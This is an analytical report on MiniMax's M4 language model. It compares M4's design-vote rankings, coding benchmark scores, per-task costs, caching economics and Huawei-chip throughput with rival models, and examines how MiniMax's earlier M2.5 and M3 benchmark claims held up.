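The same reviewer had Neon and M4 design a website for a podcast. Neon animated a spinning vinyl record, which matched the podcast's audio content and the record in its logo. The podcast's owners adopted it straight away. M4's version was flashier and included a sunrise. The reviewer thought the two styles were otherwise very similar.

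This is consistent with the tie on Design Arena. A rating averages the preferences of many voters over many requests, and one reviewer may have different taste from the average voter. The podcast was also a real client with a logo and an audience, which most leaderboard requests lack, and Neon's idea suited that client. A sunrise could win just as many votes from people who have never heard of the podcast, which may be why M4 does better with voters than with this reviewer.

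The ski game is harder to weigh against SandBase's result, because it is a single game and SandBase's comparison covers only ten tasks. Games also depend on how they play, and a judge looking at images can assess the snow and lighting but not whether the skis respond properly to the controls. If SandBase's judges didn't play with the scenes, M4 could win their votes even if it made a worse game.

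MiniMax's models were doing well on looks before M4. In October, 字母榜's *MiniMax M3.1实测* (2026) judged the cheaper M3.1 Flash Preview roughly level with Opus 5.5 on front-end work, including layout, colour and animation. The tester who ran 30 3D tests found M4 a huge improvement on M3.1 Flash. If both were right about the same kind of work, M4 would now be far ahead of Opus 5.5, but Design Arena shows no such lead. More likely, the comparison with Opus 5.5 was imprecise because it rested on a handful of examples.

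### Why M4 matches Opus 5.5 here but not on repository work

M4 is level with Opus 5.5 on Design Arena but trails it by 14 points on FrontierCode-AA. Part of the reason is that votes make differences in reliability look small. Suppose two models succeed on a share a and a share b of tasks, independently of each other, and voters always choose a success over a failure but otherwise pick at random. The first model's share of the votes is then

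0.5 + (a − b)/2

If the FrontierCode-AA scores were success rates, Opus 5.5 would win only 57% of such votes, which is a lead of 49 rating points. The difference therefore looks large as a percentage but moderate as a rating. But Opus 5.5 leads by only five points on Design Arena, so the change of scale can't be the whole explanation.

The bigger reason is probably that voters see the finished page and not the code. They can tell whether the layout is attractive, the animation is smooth and the main buttons respond, but they are unlikely to find out whether the site leaks passwords, loses data when two people save at once or breaks on an old phone. If 30% of one model's pages and 10% of another's had such a fault, the votes could still split evenly. Voters also don't have to maintain the code, whereas FrontierCode penalises changes that a project's maintainers would reject.

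The information on a page can also be wrong. 智东西 asked M4 to build a dashboard of Warren Buffett's investing career and to collect the data itself. The reviewer praised the dark design and clear layout and found that the charts worked. A reader can confirm this in a minute, but checking decades of investments against company records would take days.

Building a new web page is also different work from changing an existing repository. For a new page, M4 starts with an empty folder and can organise the code in any way. In an existing repository, it has to understand other people's decisions, change the right few lines and leave everything else working. A model can be excellent at building new pages and mediocre at changing existing code.

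Some evidence suggests that M4 can handle changes to existing code. 爱范儿 had it build a copy of the macOS desktop in a browser, then asked it to add a working web browser and fix a music player that went silent when the user dragged the progress bar. M4 found the fault in how the player reconnected its audio and fixed it. The magazine noted that many models break three old features while fixing one bug, and M4 did not. But M4 had just written that code itself, which made it much easier to change than an unfamiliar project.

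M4's training may have widened the difference. When a model builds a web page, it can look at an image of the result and correct what looks wrong, as M4 did while writing its desktop browser. Reinforcement learning can reward such corrections directly, but it is harder to reward code that will be easy to maintain in two years. MiniMax names 3D modelling, games and video among M4's strengths, so it probably worked hard on visual tasks, although Anthropic may have done the same with Opus 5.5.

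快科技's guess that M4 is weaker at back-end code would explain the gap more simply. One of 智东西's tests, an online whiteboard that several people can edit at once, did involve the back end. The reviewer found that elements could be edited and users could comment, but the article doesn't describe a test with many people editing the same object, which is when such programs are most likely to fail. Since July, Arena has had a separate Code Arena leaderboard for full-stack work, in which models build both the visible page and the software behind it. If 快科技 is right, M4 should rank lower there than on the WebDev leaderboard.

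## Cost, tokens and time per task

M4 costs less than half as much per task as Kimi K3.1 Pro and about a sixth as much as Claude Opus 5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index. But GPT-6.2 Sol costs about half as much as M4 and scores ten points higher.

### Prices per million tokens

API providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads, called input, and a higher one for the tokens it writes, called output. Output includes the model's thinking. These are the standard prices outside China, in US dollars per million tokens:

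| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M4 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 3.10 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 0.20 | 10.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | – | 10.00 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.00 | 0.15 | 15.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists the OpenAI prices, and its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists the Neon prices. Kimi's cached price is calculated from the 90% discount that Artificial Analysis lists.

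M4's output price of $3.10 is about a sixth of Opus 5.5's $20. SandBase puts it at about an eighth, which would be right for the older Opus 5. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its prices by 20% with Opus 5.5, so Opus 5 output cost $25.

Cached input is text that the provider has already processed. A model stores nothing between requests, so an agent has to resend the whole record of its work at every step. The provider can save its intermediate results and reuse them if the next request begins with exactly the same text. If the harness changes something near the beginning, for example by trimming old messages, the provider has to process everything after that point again at full price. Anthropic also charges $5 per million tokens to store new text in the cache.

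If an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, it sends 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 200,000 at the last. That is 10.1 million tokens in total, though only 200,000 of them are new. At M4's prices, this input costs $8.08 without caching and about $0.66 with perfect caching. If M4 wrote a quarter of the new text, its output would cost 16 cents. With 200 steps, the output would double but the input would roughly quadruple.

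### Cost per index task

Artificial Analysis calculates the average cost per task for each of its nine tests, then combines the averages using the index weights. The result includes the cost of failed attempts.

| Model | Effort | Index score | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 57 | about $0.94 | – |
| MiniMax M4 | max | 47 | $1.74 | 16.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | highest | 47 | $3.68 | – |
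| GPT-6 Astra | max | 57 | $6.24 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | xhigh | 61 | $6.44 | about 21 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 59 | $10.04 | – |

IT之家 reports Kimi's cost, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports Opus 5.5's, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives the GPT-6 Astra figures. The firm puts Sol's cost at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's, which works out to $0.94.

GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62. OpenAI charges at least 20% less for every type of token than it did with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model would cost at most about $5 per task if it used the same number of tokens.

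M4 and Kimi have the same index score, so M4's lower cost gives it a clear advantage over Kimi for work like that in the index. M4 compares much less favourably with OpenAI's cheaper models. Even the older GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. M4's price therefore matters most to buyers who want a Chinese model, plan to run the weights themselves, or have work that suits M4 unusually well, such as 3D scenes.

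These costs all come from version 5 of the index and aren't comparable with older figures, because the tasks have changed. On version 4.3.2, Kimi cost $2.11 and Opus 5.5 cost $5.98, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. Artificial Analysis reported in September that Gemini 4 Argon cost $3.98 at its standard price on that older version, and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26.

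### Why caching matters more than the output price

M4 wrote 143 million tokens during the index tests, about twice the median of 71.1 million for its price class. At $3.10 per million, that output costs about $443.

It also read 13.9 billion tokens, or 97 for every token it wrote. That input would cost about $695 if it were all cached and $11,120 if none were. If h is the cached share, from 0 to 1, the input cost in dollars is

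11,120 − 10,425h

Each extra percentage point of input that is cached saves about $104. Halving M4's output price would save $222, about as much as caching two more percentage points of the input. Even if all of M4's input were cached, it would cost more than the output.

The true cost is probably much closer to the lower figure. The four longest agent tests (AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode-AA and the two terminal tests) total roughly 900 attempts if M4 did each AA-Briefcase task once. If those attempts used nearly all of the input, uncached input would cost about $12 per attempt, which is hard to reconcile with an average of $1.74 per task.

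Caching can also fail. In one of the set-ups in SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX*, only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, though 96% could have. The system divided its cache into four parts, and an agent's next request often went to a part that didn't hold its earlier work. At M4's prices, the index input would cost about $8,100 with 28.8% cached and $1,100 with 96% cached. The test used M3, so it doesn't show how often M4's cache fails, but a company running M4's weights on its own servers could have the same problem.

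### Why price per token misleads

A model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it uses a lot of them. The table below shows each rival's output price and cost per task as multiples of M4's.

| Rival | Output price relative to M4 | Cost per task relative to M4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.2 times | 0.5 times |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 4.8 times | 3.7 times |
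| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6.5 times | 5.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.1 times | 3.6 times |

M4's cost advantage is smaller per task than per token in every row, and it disappears against Sol, because M4 uses more tokens. For example, M4 wrote 143 million tokens and read 13.9 billion, while GPT-6 Astra wrote 54.3 million and read 1.68 billion. M4 probably takes many more steps to finish a task, and each step adds the cost of rereading its growing record.

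Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 costs less per token than the company's Claude Opus 4.8 but more per task at its standard price, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026). At max effort, Sonnet 5 used about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6.

Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task at max effort and $0.98 at low, its lowest setting, where it scores 35. M4 costs more than $0.98 but scores 12 points higher, so running Opus 5.5 at low effort is a poor way to match M4's price.

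Failed attempts also cost money because someone has to check them. Suppose a team has a model retry a coding task until it produces an acceptable change. If each attempt costs c, checking it costs r, and the chance of success is p, the expected cost per accepted change is (c + r)/p. If p is the model's FrontierCode-AA score and c is its average index cost, M4 is cheaper than Opus 5.5 only when checking costs less than about $18 per attempt, which could be as little as 15 or 20 minutes of a programmer's time. This calculation is rough because real coding tasks may cost more or less than the index average, and a model that fails once is likely to fail again.

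### Speed and the paired trials

Artificial Analysis measured M4's output speed at 146 tokens per second, compared with about 110 for Neon and 39 for GPT-6 Astra. M4 still averages 16.9 minutes per index task, partly because it generates so many tokens. That is longer than the median of 12.9 minutes for its price class but shorter than the averages for Neon and GPT-6 Astra.

*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes a version of Kimi that is two to three times as fast for twice the price, except that cached input costs the same.

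Two early testers found M4 much slower than its US rivals:

| Trial | M4 | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, both models at max effort | $2.04, 43 minutes | Claude Opus 5.5: $8.56, 22 minutes |
| Pixel-art beach volleyball game | $1.97, 89 minutes | GPT-6.2 Astra: $12.28, 51 minutes |

SandBase quotes the first tester, who thought M4's result was better as well as cheaper. The second trial comes from 智东西. Each model did each task once, so another run could give quite different times and costs. Heavy traffic around the launch may also have slowed M4.

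M4 saves a lot of money but takes much longer. In the first trial, Opus 5.5 would have cost $6.52 more and finished 21 minutes sooner, or about $19 per hour saved. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the figure is about $16. Someone who has to wait for the result might well pay that, but there is little reason to if the agent runs overnight.

SandBase reports that M4 cost an average of $0.29 per task on the ten 3D tasks in its blind comparison, about one eleventh of the cost of Opus 5.5, which implies about $3.20 for Opus. This is nearly twice the cost advantage M4 has on the index. Different tasks or effort settings could explain the difference, since Opus 5.5's cost varies tenfold between low and max effort. SandBase chose the tasks, so the index is a better guide to the typical saving.

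### The Huawei and Nvidia comparison

MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT has three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300, and keeping M4 this cheap depends partly on that advantage. 智东西 puts M4 at 1,589 tokens per second per chip, enough for about 16 users at 100 tokens per second each. Kimi K3.1 would then produce about 530 tokens per second per chip, enough for about five users.

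The main reason is probably M4's use of memory. While a model writes, the chip needs fast access to the model's parameters and to a set of saved results for each user's text, called the KV cache. M4 needs a quarter as much KV cache per token as the previous version, according to MiniMax, and keeps most of it on solid-state drives. The system predicts which parts it will need and loads them while the chip is working on the previous layer of the network. This uses less fast memory per user, so each chip can serve more users at once.

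The threefold advantage reflects differences in both the model and the chip. For example, if M4 had six times Kimi's throughput on the same chip, a threefold advantage would mean the 950DT was half as good as the GB300 for this work. The 950DT is much weaker on paper, so M4's design probably accounts for the whole advantage and also makes up for the weaker chip. Total size doesn't explain the advantage, because Franzen puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 3 trillion parameters, only slightly more than M4.

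Software could account for some of the gap as well. MiniMax tuned M4 for Huawei's chip itself but took Kimi's figure from SemiAnalysis. In SemiAnalysis's tests of M3, one way of dividing the work among Nvidia chips gave only 60% of the throughput of another. If Kimi's set-up was slowed by a similar amount, fixing it would reduce M4's advantage from 3 times to 1.8 times.

The 1,589 figure also covers only output generation. Processing new input depends much more on computing power, where the 950DT is far behind the GB300. Agent tasks involve far more input than output, so M4's advantage on a full task could be well below threefold, especially when caching fails.

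## How MiniMax's scores for earlier models held up

MiniMax's published scores for M2.5 and M3 mostly match what outsiders measured at the time. But M3's scores did not predict well how it would do on harder tests a few months later. Other models of its generation also scored much lower on those tests, so the tests' difficulty explains most of M3's drop, though probably not all of it.

### M2.5 against Claude Opus 4.6

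In February 2026, MiniMax reported that M2.5 narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 when both models were running in the coding agents Droid and OpenCode. The benchmark was almost certainly SWE-benchVerified, because the SWE-bench team's scores for the two models are within half a point of MiniMax's OpenCode figures.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real problems in 12 open-source Python projects, and automated tests grade the solutions. In *4 posts tagged “minimax”*, Willison (2026) counts 231 tasks from the web framework Django, so nearly half the score depends on one codebase.

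The SWE-bench team ran the leading models itself that month, with one simple harness and the same instructions for all of them.

| Model | MiniMax, Droid | MiniMax, OpenCode | SWE-bench team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9 | 75.9 | 75.6 |

The published comparison held up well. M2.5 led by 0.2 points, or one task out of 500, in the team's run, and by only four tasks with Droid. Each score has a standard error of almost two points, so the two models were level on this test. Switching M2.5 from OpenCode to Droid raised its score by 3.6 points, far more than any gap between the models.

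The team's chart labels M2.5 "high reasoning" but has no such label for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 ran at a lower setting, the tie overstates how well M2.5 compares with it.

A tie on SWE-bench Verified was also weak evidence that the two models were equally capable. The top ten models all scored between 70.0% and 76.8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 came first, ahead of its successor. The tasks and their original fixes were public, so any of these models could have seen some of them in training.

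### M3's launch table

M3 followed on 1 June. MiniMax reported that it scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of repairing real software projects. The company placed M3 above GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to Claude Opus 4.7. It ran M3 on its own computers, with Anthropic's Claude Code as the harness.

MiniMax also reported that M3 scored 66.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line test in the current index. It ran M3 itself, using a harness called Terminus 2, and took the scores of the three US rivals from the official leaderboard. The leaderboard lists Opus 4.7 at 66.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.3% with the same harness, each with a margin of error of just under three points. M3 was therefore level with Opus 4.7 and probably a little behind Gemini. Opus 4.7 scored higher in Claude Code, at 69.7%, so M3 looks either level with it or almost four points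 behind, depending on the harness.

Some other results in the table are less reliable. MiniMax claimed that M3 beat Opus 4.7 on SVG-Bench, an internal MiniMax benchmark that tests drawing images in code. On BankerToolBench, a test of banking work, the grader was M3's predecessor, MiniMax M2.7.

M3's computer-use score is also uncertain. MiniMax's notes give 70.06% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating desktop programs, with up to 200 steps per task. SemiAnalysis's copy of the table in M3's online repository lists 75.2%. MiniMax may have rerun the test with a better set-up, but the five-point difference is a reason to have M4's computer use tested independently as well.

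MiniMax did publish some results in which its model trailed competitors. On PostTrainBench, in which an agent trains small models, M3 scored 0.37, behind Opus 4.7 at 0.42 and GPT-5.5 at 0.39.

### Independent results from June and July

Artificial Analysis released its first results for M3 on 8 June. M3 scored 55 on its combined index at the time, one point above two other Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) lists earlier scores of 57 for Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60 for GPT-5.5. These scores fit MiniMax's description of M3 as close to the US leaders, but not its claim that M3 was ahead of two of them on coding.

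On MMMU-Pro, a test of questions with images, M3 scored about 80% in the independent run, slightly higher than the 78.1% MiniMax reported.

MiniMax's choice of rivals made M3 look better than it was. Its launch claims did not include Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model that Artificial Analysis also compared with M3. On GDPval-AA, which rates models on tasks from 44 occupations, M3 scored about 1670 points and Opus 4.8 about 1890. With that gap, M3 would win only about 22% of comparisons between the two.

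M3 also did worse at terminal work when Artificial Analysis ran the test. Design for Online's *MiniMax M3* lists its score on Terminal-Bench Hard, a different set of command-line tasks, as 42.4%. MEO Advisors' *Terminal-Bench Hard* (2026) lists 51.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 60.6% for GPT-5.5. M3 also trailed a Chinese rival, Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max, which scored 50.8%. M3 was level with Opus 4.7 in MiniMax's Terminal-Bench run but nine points behind it in this one. The different tasks may explain part of the change, and MiniMax may also have used a set-up that suited M3.

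M3 did better in a Chinese press test, 雷峰网's *国产 Coding 争霸赛*, published on 1 July. Five Chinese models designed a coupon system and repaired faulty code for a flash sale. M3 tied with Kimi K2.6 for first on the coupon system, with 81.0 out of 100, and came first on the repair with 89.7. Opus 4.7 judged the work, and two tasks are too few to rank five models, but the result is consistent with the June index, which also placed M3 among the best Chinese models.

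### Why M3 fell from 55 to 19

M3 now scores 19 on version 5.0.2 of the index. IT之家 reports that M3 got 2% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, compared with M4's 56%, and less than 1% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with M4's 43%.

These figures come from different tests than the June scores, so they don't show that the June scores were false. The best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is now 91.4%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*, while the best on Terminal-Bench 4.0 is 67.2%. Developers of such tests add tasks that current models fail, so an older model's score can drop from good to almost zero without the model getting worse.

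All-or-nothing marking makes the fall steeper. If a model gets through each stage of a ten-stage task 70% of the time, it finishes the whole task less than 3% of the time. M3 may have done useful work on many of the tasks it failed.

The two terminal tests make up a quarter of the current index, but M3 gets only about 0.3 index points from them. Its other 19 or so points come from the rest of the index, where it averages about 25%. The terminal tests account for nearly 12 of the 28 points M4 gained over M3.

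### Whether M3's rivals fell as far

If a model has been tuned to familiar tests, its scores should fall further than its rivals' when the tests change. A developer might tune a model by training it on the test questions themselves, but it could also do so without cheating, by training the model heavily on similar tasks or picking the version that scores best on well-known benchmarks.

Artificial Analysis changed its index several times after M3's release, which gives a rough check.

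| Model | Early June | Version 4.1, mid-June | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | – |
| MiniMax M3 | 55 | 44 | 30 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | – |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 54 | 42 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52 | 44 | 31 |

The version 4.1 scores come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The version 4.3 scores come from two Artificial Analysis comparison pages, *Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort) vs. MiniMax-M3* and *Claude Opus 5 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424*.

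M3 lost 11 points in the first change, the same as Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and one less than MiMo. It then lost another 14, while DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 13. M3 fell about as far as its closest rivals, so there is little sign that it was unusually tuned to the old index. However, it went from three points ahead of DeepSeek to one point behind, and GPT-5.5 fell much less than any of them.

This comparison can't rule out that several developers tuned their models to the same familiar tests. But Gemini 3.1 Pro fell as far as M3 in the first change, so any such problem wasn't confined to Chinese models.

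The comparison also stops before version 5 of the index, in which M3's score fell to 19. The median score for open models of similar size on the current index is 23, according to Artificial Analysis. M3 is below that median, though the median may include models released well after M3.

### Terminal work and private tests

Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic released in the same month as M3, also scored near zero on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It scored 5% at high effort, while M3 scored 2%, a difference of about six successes with 198 attempts each.

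Stronger US models did much better. Terminal-Bench reports 21.1% for Opus 4.8 on version 3.0, which had most of the same tasks as 4.0 but less time for them. Opus 4.8 had scored 58.3% on Terminal-Bench Hard. If each newer task were like 2.9 of the older ones in a row, all of which had to succeed, the expected scores would be

Opus 4.8: 0.583^2.9 ≈ 21%

M3: 0.424^2.9 ≈ 8%

The 2.9 is chosen to fit Opus 4.8. M3 scored 2%, only a quarter of the predicted score, so it seems to have fallen further than harder tasks alone would explain. The calculation is crude because the two models ran on different versions, probably in different harnesses, and newer tasks may need skills that the older ones don't. It is still the best sign that M3's terminal ability was narrower than its June score suggested.

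M3 and Sonnet 5 had almost the same total on version 4.3: M3 scored 30 and Sonnet 5 scored 32. If M3 was tuned to familiar tests, it should do better against Sonnet 5 on older public tasks than on private ones.

| Test | Tasks | M3 | Claude Sonnet 5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2, rating | Public | 1304 | 1308 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Public | 39% | 36% |
| AA-Briefcase, rating | Private | 1096 | 1178 |
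| AutomationBench-AA | Private | 21% | 32% |
| AA-Omniscience, net score | Mostly private | 1 | −4 |

The first four rows fit that pattern. M3 was level on the public office-work test, GDPval-AA, but 82 points behind on the private one, AA-Briefcase. MiniMax knew the public test well because it had used public GDPval tasks in its internal evaluation of M3.

AA-Omniscience is an exception, but M3's good result there partly reflects caution. In June, M3 attempted only 30.9% of the questions and answered 15.0% of all questions correctly. Its low rate of wrong answers raises its net score but doesn't show that it knows more.

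Some tuning to familiar kinds of task therefore seems likely, but five tests against one rival are not enough to measure it. Sonnet 5 may simply be better at long office projects. MiniMax's models also showed early signs of specialisation. Willison quotes Artificial Analysis as expecting M2, released in October 2025, to do better at agent work than at general tasks, probably because of heavy reinforcement learning.

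### Yan Junjie on M3

In its launch post for M3, MiniMax described "frontier-level performance" on coding and agent work. Six months later, at the company event on 6 December, founder and chief executive Yan Junjie said MiniMax had done M3 "very badly" (非常不好), according to the business newspaper site 每经网 in *MiniMax闫俊杰复盘M3失利* (2026). Yan blamed the company's organisation, saying only one department had been working on language models when the whole company should have been.

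According to *MiniMax创始人复盘过去一年* (2026), from the business news outlet 第一财经, MiniMax began designing M4 about a year ago but then lacked the computing power, architecture, data and a large enough reinforcement learning system. Over the year it rebuilt 80% of its infrastructure and made reinforcement learning about five times as efficient.

Yan did not say that M3's published scores were wrong or that MiniMax had tuned it to benchmarks. Calling M3 a failure makes M4 look like a bigger achievement, and Yan was speaking to business partners three days after M4's launch. But Yan's criticism matches M3's later scores much better than the launch post does.

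The rise from 2% to 56% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may overstate how much better M4 is than M3 at unfamiliar terminal work, because MiniMax could have trained M4 on tasks like those in the test. M3 came too early for that. According to Yan's timeline, M4 finished most of its pre-training almost two months before the event and then went through reinforcement learning. Terminal-Bench 4.0 was already part of Artificial Analysis's index by late October, when Raschka recorded the totals for that version of the index.
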